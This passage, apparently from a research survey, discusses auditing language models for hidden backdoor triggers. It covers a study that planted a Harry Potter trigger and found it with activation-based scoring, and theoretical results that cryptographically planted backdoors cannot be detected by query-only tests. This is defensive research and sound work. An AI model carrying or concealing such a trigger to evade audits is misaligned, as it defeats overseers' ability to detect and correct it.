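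A model's outputs can contain very little evidence of a hidden behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) planted a trigger related to Harry Potter in a model and sampled 512 short texts from it. Only one was related to the planted behaviour. At that rate, another sample of 512 would have a 37 percent chance of containing no such text. A score based on the model's internal activity ranked the related text second, between two meaningless strings of numbers, so a person who read only the top few results would have found it.

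This is the most promising combination of sampling and internal evidence, because the auditor's own data doesn't need to contain the trigger. However, the model must have learned the behaviour from text that it can partly reproduce. If a dangerous behaviour arose as a side effect of training, without any example in the data, there might be nothing for the scanner to recover.

### Limits in principle

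No audit can promise to find every hidden trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) cites several theoretical papers on this, including *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* and *On the (Im)possibility of Backdoor Detection*. Broadly, such results show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models with a hidden trigger can't be told apart from clean ones by any practical test that only queries them. In both these results and Wu and Hilton's hash example, finding the right input would mean solving a problem believed to be infeasible.

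These worst cases concern models that someone deliberately built to resist detection. There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce a cryptographic lock. A rare behaviour that arises by accident is more likely to have inputs that trigger it weakly, and forecasting and importance sampling rely on such inputs. So the theory rules out a guarantee against a determined adversary, but it doesn't imply that audits can't find accidental rare behaviours.
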